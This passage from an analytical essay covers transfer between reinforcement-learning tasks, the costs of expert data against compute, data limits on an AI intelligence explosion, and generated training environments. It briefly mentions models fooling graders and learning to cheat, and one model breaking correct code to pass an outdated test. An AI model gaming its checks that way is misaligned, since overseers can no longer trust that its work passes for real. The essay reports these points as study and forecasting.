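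A second reply is that a process that doesn't generalize could still automate a great deal of work. Patel made this case himself in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A laboratory can train a model directly on the common tasks of an accountant or analyst. If a person had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer, nobody would bother to train them, but a model can do it once and then use the skill in billions of sessions. How much of a job can be automated this way depends on how often it involves problems that nobody could have prepared for. Patel thought software engineering involved such problems daily, and was willing to bet that demand for human engineers would be higher in 2028.

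The third reply is that laboratories only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn as people do. In December 2025 Patel found this very implausible because the researcher would itself lack a child's basic learning abilities. He also pointed out that laboratories were paying to teach models to make consultants' slides, which isn't necessary for automating AI research. He has since changed his mind about this reply.

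### Mechanize's analogy with GPT-3

Training on enough separate skills may eventually produce a general ability to learn new ones, a third possibility that the dilemma leaves out. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the three founders of Mechanize, argued in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) that this had already happened once with text. Before GPT-3, developers usually got the best results by fine-tuning a model for each task. GPT-3 was trained on a vast range of text and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. They expected the same from reinforcement learning once laboratories moved from a few environments to thousands of varied ones.

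They estimated how much practice this would take. They thought DeepSeek-R1 had trained on about 600,000 math problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, or about six years without a break. Using as much compute for reinforcement learning as labs then used for pretraining would require a thousandfold increase, from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and therefore about 6,000 years of tasks. They rounded this up to 10,000 years, roughly the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008.

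The starting figure looks too high. By DeepSeek's later figures, R1-Zero trained on between 88,000 and about 208,000 questions. With the same five minutes per question and the same compute, the total falls to between 800 and 2,000 years, still far more time than anyone would want to spend writing questions by hand.

Barnett and colleagues therefore proposed reusing existing software. In "replication training", a model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically, with the original program supplying the right answers. They admitted that writing good tests would still take a lot of engineering, and that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly. They also doubted that this would fully automate labour, because a model that can build from a precise specification is not necessarily good at management. In November 2026, Erdil's median date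 for full automation was still 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

The analogy between environments and web text has some experimental support. Zeng and colleagues' models did better on unfamiliar environments after training on 256 environments than on 16, although the agents in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* got worse when trained on more than about 60. But web text covers a huge number of things that no AI developer thought of testing, while an environment covers only what its builder chose to include. If builders all follow the same demand from laboratories, a thousand environments may be much less varied than one would expect.

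### Transfer between kinds of reasoning

The simplest experiments train a model on one subject and test it on another. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by about 20 percentage points whichever subject it was trained on. Scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, improved less after training on other subjects, and scores on logic and puzzles hardly moved unless the model had been trained on them.

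A model that gains 20 points in mathematics from practising puzzles probably learned most of the mathematics in pretraining, not from the puzzles. Practice with almost any checkable question would probably have taught it to use what it knew. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, similarly attributes the strong transfer in mathematics, code and science to how much of each appears in pretraining text. Performance on abstract logic, which is rarer in that text, improves little with training on other subjects. According to the survey, training on harder problems can also badly damage performance on simpler related ones, such as short programming exercises.

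*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the questions a model is trained on from the way its answers are scored. A verifier checks whether the final answer is correct. A reward model is a network trained on people's preferences to rate any answer, including answers to open-ended requests. On mathematics and code, models trained on ordinary chat requests with a reward model did nearly as well as models trained on mathematics with a verifier. But gains on open-ended requests required a reward model. Those gains grew as the training requests became more open-ended, while gains from training with a verifier levelled off whatever the requests were.

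This asymmetry makes it less likely that training a model on math will improve its legal advice. The evidence is limited, however, because the models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and each run took only 20 to 27 GPU-hours, which is probably long enough to bring out existing abilities but not to build many new ones. Besiroglu and colleagues, who build training environments, expressed similar doubts in July 2025. They wrote that current methods would produce systems that could prove theorems and solve hard puzzles, but that this would not prepare them for work whose quality is difficult to verify.

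Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems transfers to other subjects better than fine-tuning on the same problems, according to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). Experts may therefore improve a model's performance in other subjects more by writing problems with checkable answers than by writing worked solutions.

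### Transfer between kinds of agent work

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in the others. Most improved in environments they had never seen, even when these required different knowledge and actions. But some training lowered scores in other environments. After training in BabyAI, a simple grid world in which an agent follows instructions, models with 7 billion parameters lost 3.23 points on average elsewhere. Their score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

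*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents transferred better to other environments after training in ones that showed them a lot of information and required complex planning. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, point out that the study covered four environments and deliberately varied only the amount of information, so its result about planning is a correlation. That correlation could still help explain why a bare grid world prepares an agent so poorly for shopping.

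The largest jumps between subjects come from two experiments at the data vendor Surge AI. In the first, Ritchie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules, none of which involved software engineering. In the second, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding tasks and tested it on benchmarks that differed from the training tasks in several ways. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

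| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 363 office tasks | 40 similar office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| 363 office tasks | Toolathlon: long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| 363 office tasks | BFCL-V4: calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| 363 office tasks | SWE-Bench Pro: repairs to real software | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| 1,700 coding tasks | SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| 1,700 coding tasks | DeepSWE: new features in existing software | 31.0 | 43.4 |
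| 1,700 coding tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line work | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| 1,700 coding tasks | Terminal-Bench 4: longer and harder command-line work | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| 1,700 coding tasks | SWE-Marathon: building complete systems over hours | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The office result is more surprising. The trained model scored 5.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, which is about 42 of its 731 tasks. It solved 77 tasks that the original model had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

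Ritchie and colleagues compared the two models' attempts and found similar mistakes in office and software tasks. In one office task, every course in a student's schedule had to be at second-year level. The original model noted the rule and recognised that STAT1010 broke it, but chose the course anyway while fixing an overloaded semester. In a software task, it decoded some text correctly, then broke the decoding to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model avoided both mistakes. Across SWE-Bench Pro, it ran formal tests in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416.

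However, the office tasks may not account for all of the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and it could have learned good working habits from those. The experiment was also a single training run on one model, with no comparison run on the same amount of software work.

The coding experiment had no such warm-up. Its gains are significant when pooled across the benchmarks (p < 0.001) and across the three independent task sets released after Surge had collected its training data (p = 0.004). The results for SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Marathon are not significant individually, and the rise from 5% to 25% on SWE-Marathon is from one solved task to five.

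Mehta and colleagues found that the original model's failed attempts on DeepSWE usually came close to succeeding, with the median one passing 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, the model met almost all of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, which caused 16 of 137 tests to fail. Training rewarded each attempt for the share of new tests it passed, but gave no reward if the attempt broke any existing behaviour. The trained model was better at checking every requirement and preserving existing behaviour. They conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that it learned "a way of finishing work" from training.

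This explanation fits the reasoning experiments well. Practice seems to transfer when it helps a model use knowledge it already has from pretraining. If so, a fairly small stock of tasks could teach habits such as checking one's work, and laboratories would not have to buy new tasks to teach the same habits for every profession. They would still have to buy knowledge that public text lacks, such as how a particular industry's auditors decide that a debt is bad. Even the habits don't always transfer. In Surge's earlier experiment, training Nemotron 3.5 Super on repository tasks produced no gain on SWE-bench Verified.

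Surge's tasks all came from experts, so neither experiment shows that experts were necessary. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that training on 20,000 synthetic coding exercises in four environments led to better results on mathematics tests, which were not part of the training, than training on 25,000 real contest problems.

### How much data people and models need

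Transfer is closely related to sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to become competent at something new. In Dwarkesh Podcast's June 2026 essay, Patel compared people with models. If a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day, the total by age 18 is

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words.

Patel put this at about 200 million tokens and the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions. He called the difference close to a millionfold, but the ratio is 50,000 for 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

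One of three objections Patel considered is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. He replied that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes and mostly doesn't code for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution may have found good settings for learning, but the genome is too small to hold what a person learns. Another objection is that the count leaves out sight and other senses, which might bring it to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of that sensory data and are just as intelligent.

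The third objection is that bigger models learn more from each example, and the brain, with around 100 trillion synapses, may simply be bigger. Patel's answer uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for how a language model's prediction error depends on its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants measured from experiments. When a developer divides compute between size and data in the best way, the size term is β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the total error. The amount of data could then shrink by a factor of

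(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, this is 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5. So even an infinitely large model would save less than a factor of ten, and the gap is a factor of at least 50,000.

This is a strong argument that current models learn from text much less efficiently than people do. It is weaker evidence about expert data, because the formula describes pretraining, and a lab pretrains a base model only occasionally. A buyer of tasks needs to know how much *more* data a pretrained model needs for its next skill, and Patel thinks it still needs a great deal. He pointed to job advertisements for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, and estimated that each skill takes hundreds of experts, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language.

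Surge's results suggest that some improvements require less training. Mehta and colleagues used about 13,800 attempts at 1,700 tasks. A human engineer would need less practice than that to learn to reread a specification, but the amount is tiny compared with pretraining, and it helped with several kinds of work.

### Uneven data and uneven ability

Models' abilities are very uneven, which suggests that transfer is not strong, since strong transfer would let progress in one area pull up the rest. Leandro von Werra, in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, attributes the unevenness to uneven data. Models became good at programming because GitHub holds 28 million public repositories, along with records of how programmers revised and discussed their code. They became good at mathematics after developers collected far more mathematical data, up to a trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-Math, partly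 by generating new problems and solutions. They are weaker at science, where published papers describe the results but leave out most of the failed experiments and arguments that led to them.

Von Werra goes further and sees no notable signs of generalization. He writes that developers would already have superhuman models if they had superhuman data. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the Surge experiments, and a result in mathematics has made the second outdated. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. The model could not have copied the solution from its training data, because no one had found it before.

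A weaker version of von Werra's argument still holds. He notes that when a program can check answers, a model can generate attempts and learn from the ones that pass. The model can then produce data better than anything people have written, provided that checking is easy. This is true in mathematics but not in most of science, where checking a claim often means running an experiment.

Mathematics is good evidence that training transfers from easier problems to much harder ones within a subject, but not that it transfers to other subjects. Patel once asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos 3Blue1Brown, whether a system that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson said it would just be another benchmark, and he was right. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, he recalled that even within the Olympiad, the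 AI of 2024 could solve the geometry problem in 19 seconds but struggled with combinatorics.

In the same June 2026 conversation, Sanderson suggested that what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would mean for other work depends on the kind of proof. If it linked two well-understood fields, it would demonstrate a model's breadth of knowledge, which is not what models lack for office work. If it required a large new theory, he would be surprised if that ability did not spread to the rest of the economy. By the same test, the Navier–Stokes solution is evidence of wider ability only to the extent that it needed new theory.

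### Patel's change of mind

In November 2026 Patel announced that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought it was probably most of a decade away. But he had not become more optimistic about transfer. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not edit his videos.

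He changed his view of the third reply to his own dilemma. He had seen from mathematics that a system without human-like learning could solve well-defined problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. He now thinks AI research consists largely of such problems, because a laboratory can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient. A model could therefore be trained narrowly to do AI research and discover better ways to learn, which would then improve everything else. On this view, transfer between tasks can stay weak for now, because the new learning methods would eventually provide it.

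The argument depends on how much of AI research can be scored as easily as a proof. Cindy Wu, a reader, objected that the hardest part is choosing a measure that models can't cheat, which takes data and environments. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited his study of pretraining data, in which the gains came from work that AI researchers can do without experts in other fields. That is a fair answer for pretraining but not for the later stages of training, which the study didn't cover.

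Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the best reason to doubt that transfer will be a quick shortcut. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If skill at verifiable tasks transferred well, the gap should be closing. However, the gap could also grow while performance on both kinds of task improves. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

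Millidge, whose essay is the main source of the hand-engineering view, is now more optimistic about transfer than that essay might suggest. Asked in September what could prevent superintelligence by 2036, he said models might excel at everything people put into an environment but never really generalize beyond it. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning was already producing some generalization in practice (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, expected models to keep catching up in some areas while their weaker judgment in others held them back. If Schulman is right, laboratories will keep buying expert work for the lagging areas, even if each purchase also helps a little elsewhere.

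## Economic models of expert labor and compute

If Schulman is right, laboratories will be buying expert work for years. Whether its share of their costs rises or falls depends on wages, the price of compute, and how much training they can do with each task. A simple model helps show how much each factor matters.

### The cost of one task

Suppose an expert spends h hours on a task at an hourly wage of w, and a laboratory uses the task in r training runs. In each run, the model makes n rollouts that cost c each. The cost of the task per run is

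hw/r + nc,

where hw/r is the expert's labor, divided among the runs, and nc is the compute.

The best-known estimate of the compute comes from Mechanize's three founders. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected that one attempt at a hard task would soon take about 500,000 tokens. xAI was then charging $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, so each attempt would cost $7.50, and 64 attempts per run would cost $480. They assumed that a laboratory would use each task in five runs, for a total compute cost of $2,400 per task.

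If the expert's work costs $1,000, labor costs $200 for each of the five runs, or 200 / (200 + 480) = 29% of the total. If the price of compute then halves twice while wages stay the same, the cost of 64 rollouts falls from $480 to $120 and labor's share rises to 200 / 320 = 62.5%.

Labor's share depends on the total number of rollouts over the task's life:

| Rollouts over the task's life | Labor's share at $7.50 a rollout | Labor's share after two halvings |
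|---|---|---|
| 64 (one run) | 68% | 89% |
| 320 (five runs of 64) | 29% | 63% |
| 1,280 (20 runs of 64, or five runs of 256) | 9% | 29% |

Using a task for four times as many rollouts would therefore cancel the effect of the two halvings on labor's share, but the cost per run depends on how the laboratory adds the rollouts. At the original price, using the task in 20 runs instead of five lowers the cost per run from $680 to $530, while making 256 rollouts in each of five runs raises it to $2,120. The larger groups may still be worthwhile for very hard tasks. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, they cut the chance that every rollout in a group fails from 27% to less than 1%.

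### How much compute a task really uses

The $2,400 compute cost was a forecast. Erdil and colleagues said that attempts at leading laboratories' tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and they multiplied that by five to allow for a year of growth. Without that growth, compute would cost $480 over the task's life and labor would be 68% of the total. They also attributed the 64 rollouts to DeepSeek-R1's training, but R1-Zero used only 16 per question. With 16 rollouts and the fivefold growth, labor's share would be 62.5%, the same as after two halvings of the compute cost.

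The price per token is also debatable. Erdil and colleagues used the price customers pay, because a laboratory that trains on its chips cannot also sell their output. This makes sense when customers want more than the laboratory can supply, but the price includes a profit margin. If the laboratory's real cost were a third of that price, compute would come to $800 and labor's share to 56%. Counting a vendor's margin also raises labor's share. Contractors receive about two-thirds of what Mercor charges, so $1,000 of their labor would cost a laboratory about $1,500.

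In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a hard programming task takes $10 to $1,000 of compute per training run, a range that includes Mechanize's $480. Over five runs, $1,000 of labor would be 17% to 95% of the total cost. The 29% figure is therefore a useful illustration but a poor guide to what laboratories spend. Mechanize also sells expensive tasks, which look like better value when compute costs more.

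### Why expert work doesn't get cheaper as chips do

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, the price of compute would halve twice in about three and a half years.

Compute prices can also rise for a while. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the rent for an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. An increase that large would lower labor's share in the example from 29% to 23%. The shortage seems to have eased since then, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported around the end of November.

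Better chips don't lower an expert's wage, which depends on what else the expert could earn. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor's website claimed an average rate of $86 an hour. At that rate, $1,000 buys 11.6 hours. The same hours from an attorney who charges $400 an hour would cost about $4,650 and raise labor's share to 66%, slightly more than the two halvings do. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for job applicants, gives a range of $75 to $200 for expert-level work and attributes the high pay to "a genuine supply constraint".

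That constraint is much tighter in some fields than in others. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. This work needs red teamers, specialists who find weaknesses in systems by attacking them. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, McIntyre said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world".

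Suppose experts offer 1% more hours for every 1% rise in pay. To double the hours, the laboratory has to double everyone's wage, which quadruples the bill. If experts are scarcer and offer only 0.5% more hours for each 1% rise, the wage has to quadruple and the bill rises eightfold. Chips can be scarce too. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due before August or September. But factories can make more chips, while training another top red teamer takes years and may not succeed.

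Management adds to the cost of each usable task. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company could earn more if it could more easily make more tasks of the required quality. Suppose drafts cost $1,000 each, and a reviewer earning $86 an hour spends four hours on each one and rejects half. Each accepted task then costs (1,000 + 344) / 0.5 = $2,688, and labor's share rises from 29% to 53%.

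Tasks also become less useful as models improve. If the model's pass rate on a task in successive runs is 5%, 20%, 45% and 75%, a laboratory that retires tasks at 70% gets only three useful runs from it. If the task took $1,000 of labor to build, that is $333 a run, instead of $200 if it had lasted five runs. A chip also loses value, but it can still run whatever task the laboratory needs next. Harder tasks may be worth a much higher price if they last longer, since $3,000 of labor spread over 15 runs is also $200 a run.

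But copying a task costs almost nothing. If a vendor sells the same task to five laboratories and each uses it in five runs, the $1,000 of labor comes to $40 for each of the 25 runs, or 8% of the cost.

Rivals may get some of the benefit without buying the task, by training on the finished model's answers (distillation). Transformer notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this illicitly. At $7.50 an attempt, eight answers to a similar request would cost $60, compared with $3,400 for the original labor and compute. The rival gets examples to imitate but no grader, so its model can't easily surpass the original. Even so, distillation weakens the claim in DePue's *A Stargate for Data* that private data will be a lasting competitive advantage while compute is a commodity.

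### Substitutes and complements

The rise from 29% to 63% is based on the assumption that the laboratory keeps using the same amounts of labor and compute when their prices change. In practice, it might use more of whichever has become cheaper. How much it can switch depends on whether labor and compute are substitutes, meaning more of one can replace the other, or complements, meaning each is of little use without the other.

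Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is roughly the percentage by which a buyer shifts the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. In the standard model with a constant σ, a laboratory that minimizes its costs keeps

spending on labor / spending on compute

proportional to (w/c)^(1 − σ). The ratio starts at 1,000 / 2,400 ≈ 0.42, and two halvings of the price of compute make w/c four times as large.

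- With σ = 0, the laboratory can't change the mix. The spending ratio quadruples to 1.67, and labor's share is 63%.
- With σ = 1, it uses four times as much compute for each hour of labor, so labor's share stays at 29%.
- With σ = 2, it replaces so much labor with compute that labor's share falls to 9%.

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, and compare using cheap tasks with expensive compute to putting "cheap tires on a Ferrari". They predict that spending on the two will rise in proportion, as it would if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 1. If σ were lower, cheaper compute would raise labor's share of spending.

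There is fairly good evidence that *tasks* and compute are complements. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model for another 3,600 GPU-hours on a nearly exhausted set of problems, it gained only half a point. But *expert labor* and compute can still be substitutes, because a laboratory can use compute to have models write and check the tasks. Transformer cites guesses that laboratories use around 20% of their compute to generate data. For OpenAI, 20% of the $19 billion in compute spending projected for 2026 would be $3.8 billion, more than half of DePue's estimate of what all the data vendors earn. The two camps disagree largely about how well this substitution works.

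### Why poor tasks waste compute

Suppose only 30% of tasks that cost $100 teach the model anything, compared with 90% of tasks that cost $1,000. If the laboratory also spends $2,400 on compute for each task, the cost per useful task is (100 + 2,400) / 0.3 = $8,333 for the cheap tasks and (1,000 + 2,400) / 0.9 = $3,778 for the expensive ones. The expensive tasks are better value because the laboratory wastes less compute on tasks that teach the model nothing. If compute cost only $100 a task, the cheap tasks would be better value, at $667 per useful task against $1,222. The cost per useful task is the same for both when compute costs $350 a task.

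This calculation assumes that the laboratory can't spot a bad task until it has spent the full $2,400. Suppose instead that eight trial rollouts, costing $60, reveal every bad task in advance. A useful task then costs (100 + 60) / 0.3 + 2,400 = $2,933 from the cheap supplier and $3,578 from the expensive one, so the cheap supplier is again the less expensive choice.

Real screening isn't that reliable. Trial rollouts reveal tasks that no attempt can pass, but a task whose grader the model can fool may have a normal pass rate. Training on such a task is worse than useless because it teaches the model to cheat. The case for expensive tasks is therefore strongest where faults are hard to detect. Xiaomi's search for exploits before training can weaken that case by finding such faults.

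Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that AI labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars for a typical training task and move away from generating tasks with software. Barber and Denain's sources later reported prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi have automated more of the work of creating tasks. The largest American labs may have followed the prediction more closely, but they haven't published enough to tell.

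### What a billion dollars buys

Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI would spend about $30 billion in 2025, so 5% of its budget would be $1.5 billion. He calculated how many environments $1 billion would buy at different prices. The table adds the cost of the compute needed to train on all of them, using Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per environment and Greenblatt's range for a single run.

| Price of each environment | Number for $1 billion | Compute at $2,400 each | Compute at $10 to $1,000 each |
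|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | $24 billion | $100 million to $10 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | $2.4 billion | $10 million to $1 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $240 million | $1 million to $100 million |

At $100 per environment, about the price of an hour of a decent software engineer's time, a laboratory could afford to buy 10 million environments but not to use them fully. By Mechanize's figure, the compute to do so would cost more than the $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on all its research and development in 2026. Greenblatt thought it reasonable for making an environment and training on it to cost within the same order of magnitude. He also expected builders to make similar environments in batches. At $100 each, the budget for a batch of 1,000 would cover about 1,000 hours of engineering.

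Greenblatt argued that improvements in reinforcement learning environments had probably driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so their effect was already part of the trend. He was replying to people who thought laboratories had so far scaled up reinforcement learning on crude environments, and who expected abilities to jump once the environments were good. If laboratories now put more effort into environments, he said, they would be taking it from other work that was nearly as productive. He counted only about two advances in 20 years that had clearly broken the trend: deep learning at scale and perhaps large-scale pretraining.

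This is a good argument against expecting a jump, but it doesn't show that environments are unimportant. Greenblatt thought that progress would have slowed without a steady supply of such advances. If he is right, a lab that stopped improving its environments would presumably fall below the trend.

Progress was then faster than Greenblatt had forecast. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote in spring 2026 that models' time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that they complete half the time, had doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. He expected 2026 to be faster still. His main reasons included unexpectedly strong new models, a coming increase in training compute and better software for running agents, but not better environments. The faster progress therefore doesn't by itself refute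 his argument about environments.

### The value of the next dataset

DePue argues that, unlike with most goods, buyers value each additional unit of data more than the one before, because the last small improvement can turn a system that handles 99% of a job into one that needs no human help. DePue calls this "O-ring logic", after the economists' term for production in which one weak part can ruin the whole.

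Suppose a job has 50 steps and any mistake spoils the result. Raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 91% increases the chance of finishing the job from 0.5% to 0.9%. Raising it from 98% to 99% increases the chance from 36% to 61%, so the second improvement is worth far more to an employer. The effect is weaker when a model can detect and correct its mistakes, as it often can in programming.

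A more valuable dataset may also be more expensive, because the last few cases in a job tend to be rare and fewer people know how to handle them. DePue thinks that laboratories will pay anyway and that the speed of automation will depend on how fast they can collect data about the economy. A more efficient learning method would help, but DePue doesn't want to rely on one, and points out that no method can learn knowledge that nobody has recorded.

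Forethought's September 2026 analysis takes a longer view and distinguishes between shortages of quantity, quality and coverage:

- **Quantity** means more of what a laboratory already has, such as another thousand bank reconciliations of the same difficulty.
- **Quality** means teaching the same skills to a higher standard, for example with harder reconciliations or an expert's careful solutions.
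- **Coverage** means adding missing skills. A laboratory may have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anyone built them.

DePue's argument is mainly about coverage. A program can often increase quantity cheaply, but better quality and wider coverage usually require someone who knows the work.

Forethought also describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data a laboratory can extract from human experts and the things they have made. Filtering web pages, hiring bankers and having models copy existing software all bring training data closer to this ceiling. To exceed it, AI systems have to construct better material themselves, for instance by thinking at length about each problem and then training on the result. Forethought expects this to be possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. But constructing such material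 will be harder than extracting knowledge people already have.

Forethought examines whether this would prevent a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI software and so become better at research, with little growth in hardware. Forethought expects a slowdown but not a halt. Better software needs less compute and less data to reach the same abilities, and researchers can reuse data across experiments, so rapid progress doesn't require a rapidly growing supply of data.

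Forethought also argues that passing the ceiling makes every later step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. This conclusion depends on the proportion staying constant. If the first advance took 1.5 times as long, the second 2.25 times and the third 3.375 times, each would take about 18 months and progress would no longer accelerate. The proportion might grow in this way, because training data far beyond human ability may be proportionally harder to make than data slightly beyond it.

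New methods would cause further delay. Today's models learned about current AI techniques from millions of posts and a vast amount of code, but no such material would exist for a technique that an AI had just invented. The AI would have to write it or learn from far fewer examples. Forethought would be surprised if all these problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long. It is less confident about the period before the explosion, and thinks that data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research if skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly to other tasks.

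Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate from past efficiency gains, many of which may have come from better data, a weakness Forethought acknowledges. In Patel's experiment with small models, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gains, which supports this concern. If human material made those improvements unusually easy, the forecasts are too optimistic. But data in many areas has already been approaching its limit, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

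### When more money is enough

The claim that expert data scales with money is most plausible for ordinary professional work. If laboratories' spending reaches the $100 billion a year that DePue forecasts for 2030, and two-thirds of it goes to experts at $100 an hour, it would buy 667 million hours of work, or about 333,000 full-time jobs. A workforce that huge is possible if it is spread across many professions and countries. Reusable tasks and graders would let laboratories get more training out of each hour.

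Extra spending achieves less when only a few people can do the work. A laboratory can outbid its rivals for the best red teamers, but then the rivals have fewer. It can hire less skilled people instead, but McIntyre warns that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

Companies may also refuse to sell their records, because private knowledge often gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects laboratories to get around this by paying very high prices, or by training a model that only the company can use. The second arrangement protects the company's secrets, but the laboratory can't use the data to improve its models for everyone else.

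Spending more money can't easily shorten the time it takes to collect some kinds of expert data. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the publication Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, it would take months to gather enough recordings to begin, and the first attempt at using them would fail. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience. That would work well for accountants, who could record 4,000 month-end closings, but it would not show whether a factory that opened during those four months was still profitable ten years later.

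## Experiments in which an algorithm chooses or invents the tasks

Laboratories would need fewer recordings and experts if an algorithm could work out what a model should practise next. Researchers were trying this years before companies began selling environments, first with simulated robots and game characters and later with language models.

### Clune's proposal

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed that researchers stop designing the parts of an intelligent system by hand and instead build an algorithm that learns as many of them as possible. The algorithm would have to learn the network's design, the learning rule and the environments in which the system trains. Clune thought the environments were the hardest of these and the least studied. Building them by hand would be slow and expensive, and people might not know which ones were needed or in what order.

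Clune's argument closely follows the bitter lesson, which he cites, and also draws on computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-written ones. He expected the same to happen to training material, which Sutton's essay hardly discusses. But he also expected hand-built systems to perform better in the near to middle term, which fits the current market for expert data quite well.

Clune's best evidence was evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone setting the problems. But evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and Clune admitted not knowing how to reward an environment generator.

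### Terrains that evolve with their walkers

Clune had already helped to build a small example. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained neural networks to steer a two-legged figure across a two-dimensional obstacle course. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, and then repeats three steps:

1. It slightly changes terrains whose walkers already do well, for example by widening a gap. It keeps a new terrain only if its walker, copied from the old terrain, scores between 50 and 300 there (230 counts as success), and it gives priority to unfamiliar terrains.
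2. It trains each walker on its own terrain.
3. It tries the walkers on one another's terrains, and replaces a walker if another one does better.

The third step was essential. One walker had learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. A copy of it, placed on a terrain with stumps, had to learn to stand up and jump. POET then moved the copy back to the flat ground, where it eventually scored 349, while the original reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues turned these transfers off, POET solved no terrains in the hardest category.

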